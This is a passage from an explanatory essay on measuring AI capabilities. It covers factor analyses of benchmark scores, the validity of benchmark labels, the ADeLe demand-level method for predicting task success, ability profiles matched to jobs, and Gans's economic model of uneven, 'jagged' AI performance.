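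Model size could inflate correlations in the same way. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, the main factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns regards this factor as a stand-in for size. When he included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, he found three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

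His results do not show that size was responsible for the split. An analysis that used rescaled scores but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have produced it. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%. Even a factor that tracked size perfectly could be a general capability, since being larger may make models better at many things.

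### Earlier studies, and whether the general factor is weakening

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of several abilities. Across 29 models and 27 tasks, three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, which they attributed to the small number of models.

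The separation may have arisen because only some of the 29 models had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. Developers now tune nearly all commercial models, so newer data would show little of this contrast.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They expected four broad abilities beneath a general one, but their statistical model with four abilities failed. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–50% in people, and a weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

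The comparison with people exaggerates how uniform the models are. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and several came from the same set of exam questions. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or more, which suggests they were practically one test. AI tests also contain hundreds of questions and models do not get tired, so their scores are less noisy. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure.

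Later studies found even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts a single factor at 75% of the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
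| Zhu, before adjusting for date | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer, before adjusting for date | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies in the table used different methods and different mixes of models, so their figures don't establish a trend. The highest figure also comes from the fewest tests, and Epoch AI's analysis, with a more varied set of benchmarks, gave only about half. The number of factors also depends partly on convention. Zhu cites another 2026 study that found eight factors in 60 models using a more permissive rule for keeping factors.

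Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. He analysed models from four periods separately, using the same four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component explained 79% of the variance up to February 2023, 92% from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% after that. He thinks all developers at first relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering.

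The 64% figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to draw any conclusion about the number of dimensions. He checked the earlier periods by randomly shuffling the scores, which removes any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty produced a first component that explained 64% or more of the variance, and chance can produce such a figure even more easily with four. The figure therefore does not establish that the general factor has weakened, or even that one existed among those four models.

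The fall between the two middle periods has better support. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer rules out release dates as the cause because six months is too short for much of a trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, so progress over time could have inflated the 92%. By the later period, some models were also scoring close to full marks on the easier benchmarks. Their ranking then depends on small, partly random differences, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks even if the underlying abilities are still correlated.

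### Deep or contingent

For forecasting, the reason models' scores rise together matters more than the exact percentage. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all.

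Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores, but they imply different forecasts. In the deep world, weaknesses will tend to shrink as models improve generally, even if nobody works on them. Dangerous abilities could also emerge this way, without any developer intending them. In the contingent world, a weakness shrinks when someone pays to fix it, so models might remain bad at a job with few potential customers for a long time. Progress would also depend on continued investment, since improvement in one area would do little for others.

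There are past examples of each possibility. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries. Even that is ambiguous, since training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others.

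Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they cannot have been trained on, and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep world. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of test. The games of ARC-AGI-3 looked like a good candidate when they were new, but scores rose from under 1% to more than 60% during 2026, which could have come from better general ability or from work aimed at such games. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training a model further in one domain and measuring what happens in unrelated ones.

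Zhu's study gives a rough idea of how much a profile's shape adds to prediction. He tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation. Replacing that average with three factors, which preserve some of the profile's shape, raised the figure to 81%. The gain was similar for the academic benchmarks, but it disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. For choosing among current models, then, the average level provides most of the useful information and the shape adds a little. This finding applies only to tasks that resemble existing benchmarks, and it doesn't cover weaknesses that all the models share.

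### The problem of units

The ECI can put models in order, but the distances between them are harder to interpret. The zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark, and Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Arbitrary choices like these are harmless in themselves, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. But Epoch AI also calls the scale linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

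The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps come from the logistic curve and not from the models. On a curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but make the second step larger or smaller. Switching curves would hardly change the order of the models, but it might change statements such as "progress was twice as fast this year."

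Whether AI progress looks steady or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates closely track the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Each extra 0.19 units of capability corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains in capability appear as exponential growth in time horizon. The essay points out that if time horizons are taken literally as capability, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

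A disputed speed-up in 2024 shows why this matters to forecasters. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units per year until April 2024 and by 0.69 per year afterwards. The essay suggests that progress may only have seemed to speed up because the benchmarks had changed. Many benchmarks released around then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models, and their slopes were about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive. But the method for detecting speed-ups is unreliable, since it gave false alarms in 38% of the histories that Ho and colleagues simulated without a speed-up.

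Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting concrete results, such as when a model will reach 85% on a certain benchmark or finish a certain job without help. These predictions can be checked even if we don't know the right unit for measuring capability, but a forecast made by extending a straight trend line still depends on the scale used to plot the data.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

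All these analyses depend on benchmark scores, and a profile that labels the scores "reasoning" or "knowledge" also depends on those labels being accurate. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They applied two requirements from the social sciences: benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models similarly, and they should agree with each other more than with benchmarks meant to measure something else.

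The capability benchmarks often failed the second requirement. Two reasoning benchmarks frequently ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. In some cases the test's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model, mattered more than its supposed subject. *AI Cartography* (2026) reports a related result from another leaderboard, where benchmark labels only partly explained the patterns that remained after a general factor linked to model size was removed.

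The safety benchmarks failed the first requirement more often, because benchmarks with the same label correlated only weakly. A good score on one bias test therefore gives little assurance of a good score on another. BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ followed their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. In their 2023 study, Burnell and colleagues had already found that BBQ was among the tasks most closely tied to their reasoning factor. A buyer who takes high BBQ accuracy as a sign of fairness may mostly be seeing reasoning ability.

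Reasoning and knowledge may be separate abilities in AI models even if models that are better at one are always better at the other. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a range that wide raises the correlation between any two capability benchmarks, as does a wide range of release dates. Correlations between total scores cannot show which abilities a benchmark requires. To find that out, researchers have to rate what each question demands, as Zhou and colleagues do with their demand scales.

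## Predicting success on new tasks from what they demand

Zhou and colleagues use their demand scales to predict which questions an AI system will get right, a method they call ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels). They described it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

They illustrate it with a system that has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose the abilities are language, logic, knowledge and spatial reasoning.

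| | Language | Logic | Knowledge | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system is predicted to fail because its logic ability is two levels lower than the task demands. This comparison also explains the failure and suggests that a system with better logic, or a version of the task that needs less of it, would prevent it.

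### Rating the questions

ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences or everyday life. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in places like textbooks and websites, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. These extra measures matter because a system can pass a hard question it has memorised, or fail an easy one that strings together ten simple sums.

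Every scale has a rubric describing levels from 0 (not required) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions for each level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues tried to make the levels comparable across scales by imagining random groups of people. A question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 would almost always include someone who could answer it but a group of 100 often would not. Each higher level requires a group ten times larger. They used this as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, not as a measurement, so level 4 ability in logic and level 4 ability in social understanding may not be equally rare among people.

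OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the same job would have taken them roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

A language model may be an unreliable judge of what makes questions hard for language models, so five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings against their own on a sample of 50 questions per scale. Three of them rated each question, and they settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an agreement index where 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on average against their consensus, while the human raters had scored 0.83 among themselves before the discussion. GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics about as consistently as the researchers do, though this doesn't establish that the rubrics capture what makes a question hard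 for an AI system.

The ratings help show whether benchmarks measure what their labels claim. The designers of one benchmark, taken from a civil service examination, said it measured logical reasoning, but its questions also demand considerable ability on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of demands that they can hardly separate a good system from a very good one. The ADeLe Team later checked 14 benchmarks. For each one, the team listed the abilities that its designers claimed it measured or that it did measure, then calculated the share that were both claimed and measured. The highest share was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine of the 14 got 0%.

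*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) supports the general point without using ratings of the questions. In three models, the paper located the parameters that mattered most for each of ten abilities, disabled them, and measured how the models' scores changed on ten benchmarks. Most benchmarks drew on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels drew on different mixtures.

### From answers to ability scores

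To build a profile, testers run a model on all the questions and plot its success rate at each demand level, separately for each ability. But a model may fail a question with a high demand for science because the question also requires logic. So for each level of an ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions whose demands on all other scales are at that level or lower.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and the natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions. The model's ability score is 4.3, the demand level at which an S-shaped curve fitted to its success rates falls to 50%. The model still fails some questions below 4.3 and passes some above it.

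An ability score should change little when the mix of questions changes. Llama answered 62% of those science questions correctly. If testers included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on which other models have taken the test, whereas the results of factor analysis do.

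High ability scores are less reliable. After the filtering, level 5 has 699 questions for the natural sciences but only 51 for quantitative reasoning and 13 for understanding other minds. The best models still succeed on many level-5 questions, so their success curves may not fall to 50% until levels that no question covers. To make the curves fall, Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the weight in the fit. An ability score above 5 therefore depends a good deal on that assumption.

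### What size and reasoning training changed

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models: six from OpenAI, ranging from the early Babbage-002 to o1; five of Meta's Llama models; and four small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, a method called distillation.

Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, so they were high for the largest models and low for the small and distilled ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters, but that result rests on about 300 questions. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly all the scales.

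A forecaster who knows how a developer is building its next model can use these patterns. A small model with reasoning training is likely to be much better at jobs that depend on logic than at those that depend on recalling facts. Giving it reference documents might make up for its weaker recall.

The curves also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), they reached contradictory conclusions because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the *Nature* paper, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Asking up to what level a model can reason is therefore more useful than asking whether it can reason at all.

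All 15 models predate the March 2025 preprint, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that developers have since released much more powerful ones. Since o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, a current model would probably exceed the highest level on more of the scales. The relationships with size and training may still hold, but the individual profiles are out of date.

### How accurate the predictions are

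For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its only inputs are the question's 18 demand levels and unguessability.

The program learns from the model's past successes and failures without using the model's ability scores. The program's accuracy is therefore evidence that the demand ratings are informative, but only indirect evidence for the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues say that one can also predict success by comparing a profile with a question's demands, as in the example with four abilities, but that the trained predictor is better.

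They compared it with two other predictors. One was also a random forest, but its input was an average of numerical codes for the words in the question. The other was a small Llama model they trained on the full text of the questions.

The predictor was evaluated on two measures, AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, while one that predicts the model's average score for every question scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 65% of the questions to which the predictor gave a 70% chance, the gap for those questions is 0.05.

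The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each cell lists AUROC first, then calibration error.

| Questions come from | Demand ratings | Word codes | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

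On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand ratings separate successes from failures no better than the trained Llama does, but their probabilities are more accurate. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training on them took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The ratings predict success better than Llama does on new benchmarks, the closest of the three conditions to giving a system an unfamiliar job.

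Even there, an AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor ranks the failure as the likelier success about a quarter of the time. Results were worse for the reasoning models. AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a shortage of very hard questions and to benchmarks covering different combinations of demands. Unless the questions improve, the method's accuracy on a recent reasoning model will probably be closer to its accuracy on o1 than on GPT-4o.

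Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks. That figure isn't comparable to an AUROC of 0.75, because accuracy depends on how often the model succeeds. GPT-4o answered 71% of the preprint's questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate on them.

The predictor worked almost as well with only its six most informative inputs, with AUROC generally falling by 0.01 to 0.03. Predictions were still fairly good using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, so part of the method's success comes from measuring how familiar, long and guessable exam questions are. That part may not carry over to work, where tasks don't usually come with multiple-choice answers. The ADeLe Team conclude that the initial choice of abilities matters less than testing whether they predict anything, which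 is reassuring given how much the proposed lists differ.

GPT-4o's several roles in the study are another reason for caution. It rated the questions and helped grade the answers, and the researchers dropped questions on which it and a second grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagreed about GPT-4o's own answers. GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models. This may be a coincidence, since Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable, but repeating the study with an unrelated rater would help show whether it is.

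*Beyond Scores* (2026) offers some independent support for using several abilities. It estimated fine-grained mathematical abilities for 41 models and used them to predict the models' answers to unseen questions from three mathematics benchmarks, with average AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89. The unseen questions came from the same benchmarks as the questions used to estimate the abilities, which makes prediction easier. A rival method with a single ability scored exactly 0.5 because it assigned every new question the same difficulty and so could not tell them apart. The comparison therefore doesn't show that several abilities predict better than one good estimate of difficulty.

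### When a strength can cover a weakness

The prediction of failure in the example with four abilities was based on the assumption that the weakest ability is decisive. A random forest fits whatever pattern is in the data without that assumption, but an employer can't learn from it whether better knowledge would make up for poor logic. Prunty and colleagues, whose August 2026 study builds on ADeLe, use a formula that makes the assumption explicit.

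They start from the margin on each ability, which is the system's level minus the task's demand. Abilities that the task doesn't require drop out. The remaining n margins, m₁ to mₙ, combine into a single number z, which a logistic curve turns into a chance of success:

z = α − (1/τ) × ln((e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τmₙ)) / n)

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The intercept α raises or lowers the chance of success on every task. The setting τ determines how much the weakest ability counts. As τ approaches 0, z becomes α plus the average of the margins, so strengths compensate fully for weaknesses. As τ grows large, only the lowest margin counts, and the task is a pure bottleneck. Prunty and colleagues call this way of combining margins a soft minimum because the result can fall anywhere between the average and the true minimum.

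The example task requires logic, with a margin of −2, and knowledge, with a margin of +3. If those margins were on Prunty and colleagues' scale, with α set to 0 and τ to 1, we would average e² (7.39) and e⁻³ (0.05) to get 3.72. The logarithm of 3.72 is 1.31, so z would be −1.31 and the chance of success would be 21%.

The table shows the chance of success under three settings for the original system and for two possible successors, each two levels higher on one ability.

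| How abilities combine | Original system | Knowledge +2 | Logic +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (τ near 0) | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| Soft minimum (τ = 1) | 21% | 21% | 66% |
| Weakest ability only (τ very large) | 12% | 12% | 50% |

If strengths compensate for weaknesses, a forecaster only needs to know how much a system improves overall. With τ at 1, however, better knowledge raises the chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the same gain in logic triples it. Two forecasters who agree on the system's profile and rate of progress could therefore still differ by years about when it will be able to do the job if they disagree about τ.

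### Whether the method can recover a known profile

To estimate profiles with this formula, Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and began with 18 abilities that most work draws on, such as planning, working memory and language. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rated the questions on every ability. The two models' ratings hardly correlated for attention (0.09) and for remembering to carry out a plan (−0.03), so the researchers dropped both abilities. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

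Prunty and colleagues also point out that, for every ability they kept, the two raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. This is weak reassurance, because the raters came that close on 79% and 82% of questions for the two abilities that failed the check. Near-agreement is easy because most of the demands are at low levels.

Tasks that demanded more of one ability tended to demand more of others, which makes it hard to tell which ability caused a failure. The researchers therefore merged the 16 abilities into eight. One of the eight combines planning, knowing how to carry out learned tasks, imagining what might happen and spatial navigation, so the profile cannot show that a system plans well but navigates poorly.

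They tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose true ability levels they had chosen. They generated each system's answers with the formula, estimated its profile from those answers, and compared the estimates with the true levels. They set τ to 1, which gave a correlation of 0.76 between true and estimated levels for the worst-recovered ability, compared with 0.72 with τ at 2 and 0.61 when strengths fully compensated for weaknesses.

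Prunty and colleagues chose the value that made profiles easiest to recover from this set of questions, so their choice is not evidence of how real tasks combine abilities. They used the same value to generate the answers and to analyse them. The simulation shows that the estimation works if the formula is right. They acknowledge that the formula still has to be tested on real tasks.

The simulation also exposed a problem with giving each system its own intercept, α. Raising all of a system's levels by 1 and lowering its α by 1 leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the data show which of the system's abilities are stronger than others, but hardly anything about how strong it is overall. Using one intercept for all the systems removes the ambiguity.

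| Correlation between true and recovered values | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the profile | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Level of the profile | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 is probably optimistic for real systems, because the simulated ones all shared an intercept. Zhou and colleagues found that early models fail even undemanding questions because they don't follow instructions well. If real systems differ in this basic reliability, assuming a shared intercept will make the difference look like one in ability. The levels are also relative to the systems in the analysis and may shift when researchers add another, so comparing levels from separate analyses could mislead a buyer.

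### The profiles of six systems

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Gemini models from Google and three small models from OpenAI. The table shows three of these models and the average of all six, on a scale where each extra level multiplies the underlying ability by about 2.7.

| Capability | Average of six | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.73 |
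| Social understanding | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.32 | 4.18 |
| Language | 4.02 | 5.03 | 4.07 | 4.93 |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 4.90 | 2.91 | 2.21 |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 2.67 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 4.25 | 2.31 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning about causes and uses | 1.22 | 1.44 | −0.51 | 2.05 |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.58 | 0.19 |

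Besides planning better, Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly ahead of the four weakest systems at combining information.

The broad pattern of strong factual knowledge and trouble with objects is more trustworthy than the individual numbers. No question demanded level 5 of any ability, and few demanded level 4, yet five of the six systems have factual knowledge levels between 5.7 and 6.3. Levels that far above the hardest questions show only that the systems rarely failed for lack of knowledge. The exact numbers depend partly on the formula and on the starting assumption that levels cluster around 3.

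Some of the contrasts are also strange. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the fewest questions correctly (45%) and is far behind the other five models on knowledge, but it is the best of the six at keeping track of objects. GPT-5 nano scores 2.22 for language and GPT-4o mini scores 4.93, although 97% of the questions required only level 1 or 2 in language. These differences may be real, but the estimates for abilities that questions often require together are correlated, so the method may sometimes attribute a failure to the wrong ability.

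The weakness with objects is milder in the raw scores. On average, the systems correctly answered 46% of the questions that involve unseen objects, compared with 59% of those that require factual knowledge, a group that includes nearly all the questions. Prunty and colleagues tested the systems without tools and mostly on text. They note that software that records where things are would in effect supply the missing ability.

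### Matching profiles to work

To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six areas of work, from warehouses to client care, and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching or managing people. For each activity, they then imagined equipping a robot helper, chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

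In the standard setting, a system's suitability for an activity is the average of its levels, weighted by the points. If an activity is 60% planning and 40% language, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.6 × 4.25 + 0.4 × 5.03 = 4.56, and GPT-4o mini scores 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 4.93 = 1.99. If the weights were 10% and 90%, the scores would be 4.95 and 4.44, and GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model, might be good enough.

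Real activities differed much less than this. In nearly all of them, employees gave the most points to planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and practical know-how. As a result, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was always second. The order changed mainly among the weaker systems, where GPT-4o mini ranked above the others for building rapport. Zhu likewise found that the shape of a model's profile adds only a little information beyond its overall level when choosing among current models.

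The scores are more useful for comparing activities. Averaged over the six systems, administration (3.47), researching (3.31) and communicating (3.24) scored highest, and long-term planning (2.50) and using physical tools (2.43) scored lowest. Multiplying suitability by how important employees consider each activity moves researching to the top. At one company that supplied 35 responses, communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities. Problem solving and computer use were just as central to the work there, but most of the systems were less suited to them.

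The weights reflect how important each capability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands, so the scores don't show whether a system can do the work. Planning one meeting and planning a year of deliveries to a hundred shops could both be weighted 60% planning and 40% language. GPT-4o mini's score of 1.99 might be enough for the meeting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.56 might not be enough for the deliveries. Prunty and colleagues therefore suggest using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

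The survey also depends on people noticing which abilities they use. Respondents seldom chose spatial reasoning or keeping track of unseen objects, and Prunty and colleagues attribute this to people doing both largely automatically. Because the systems are weakest at tracking objects, leaving it out probably makes their scores too high for work that depends on it.

For coding, by contrast, the ranking may understate what AI can do. Coding came only eleventh of the 18 activities, below listening and building rapport, which is hard to reconcile with how widely programmers use AI systems. The small number of respondents who rated it, about 20, may be one reason. Prunty and colleagues suggest another, which is that people rely on planning and practised skill to write code, whereas AI systems often succeed by recognising patterns. A list of the abilities a person needs for a job can then make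 the job look harder for AI than it is.

Prunty and colleagues recommend rating samples of actual work with the same rubrics as the test questions, which would supply the missing demand levels. For most jobs, nobody has yet collected suitable samples. Much office work would also be harder to grade than the questions in ADeLe, from which Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require long passages or have several valid answers. To predict success on such work from demand ratings, an organisation would first have to decide what counts as success, then check the predictions against pilot results.

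## Economic models of uneven systems at work

An employer can estimate how often a system will fail in her firm if she knows how often it fails at each kind of task and the firm's task mix, meaning how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose a system gets 2% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks wrong. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, its error rate is 16%. The rate is 27.2% in a firm where 90% of tasks are hard, and 4.8% where 10% are hard.

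The gap between the error in use and the error on the benchmark is a sum over the types of task:

gap = Σ (share in use − share on the benchmark) × error rate

For the first firm, hard tasks contribute (0.9 − 0.5) × 30 = 12 percentage points and easy tasks contribute (0.1 − 0.5) × 2 = −0.8, so the gap is 11.2 points. This figure is exact only if the system fails as often on the firm's hard tasks as on the benchmark's hard tasks. Otherwise, the firm needs error rates from its own work.

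The task mix also affects when a system becomes useful. If both firms can tolerate errors in 5% of their tasks, the second can use the system now. The first has to wait until the error rate on hard tasks falls from 30% to about 5.3%. Even eliminating all errors on easy tasks would only lower the first firm's overall error rate from 27.2% to 27%.

### Artificial jagged intelligence

The economist Joshua Gans built a theory of AI adoption around the gap between a system's benchmark score and its performance in use. Gans (2026) concludes in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a system does more damage in use than its benchmark score suggests if and only if an organisation most often uses it for the tasks it handles worst. It seems to be a rewritten version of his January 2026 paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which sets out the mathematics.

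The earlier paper compares a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system gets right, and the system is less reliable where the span between pylons is longer. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average span experienced by someone crossing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the safe limit is an average of 6 metres, the bridge appears safe by the simple average but not by the average a person crossing it experiences. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

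In the formal model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer drifts randomly from one task to the next. The system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them. At a distance d into a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at the known points and highest halfway between them, and it averages X/6 over the gap.

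If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap length is 1/λ, but the gap that a task falls in has an average length of 2/λ. The average error in use is then 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) measured by a benchmark with one question per gap. For other patterns of gaps, the ratio of error in use to benchmark error is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the ratio is 6.8/5 = 1.36.

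Users in this model can see a system's benchmark score but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. A perfect answer is worth 1, and an error reduces that value by the size of the error divided by q, the user's tolerance for mistakes. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Using the system for every task is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A firm that relies on the benchmark will adopt the system once q reaches 1/(6λ), so if its tolerance lies between the two values, it will adopt a system that makes its work worse.

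Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as a bridge with more pylons, so scaling makes failures rarer without making the system more even. Splitting every span in half gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the experienced average falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. The bridge now meets the safety limit, but the longer spans still cover 80% of the distance, and the experienced average is still 1.36 times the plain average.

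That result depends on new knowledge arriving in the same pattern as the old. A developer who put both new pylons under the 8-metre span would lower the experienced average to about 2.5 metres. In practice, this would mean collecting training data or adding tools for the subjects where the system fails. In the model, this targeted work becomes more valuable relative to general scaling as coverage gets denser.

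The doubling of error also holds only if users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that the training data cover well, error in use could be lower than on the benchmark. Some benchmarks, such as the 204-task BIG-bench, also deliberately include many rare and difficult tasks. The rewritten paper's conditional conclusion is therefore safer than any fixed correction factor.

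An organisation has to count its own tasks to find out the direction of the gap. Gans recommends that AI providers report scores by category so that buyers can reweight them. For example, the knowledge benchmark MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a law firm could give most of the weight to the legal ones. The weights should also reflect whether some mistakes are much more serious than others.

### Jobs made of linked steps

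The task-mix calculation treats each task as separate, but in many jobs one failed step ruins the result. If a job has ten steps and a system succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes the whole job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If its success rate on one step drops to 60%, it completes the job only about 55% of the time, although its average success rate per step is still 95%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody catches them. If a person took over the weak step and did it right 99% of the time, the job's success rate would return to about 90%.

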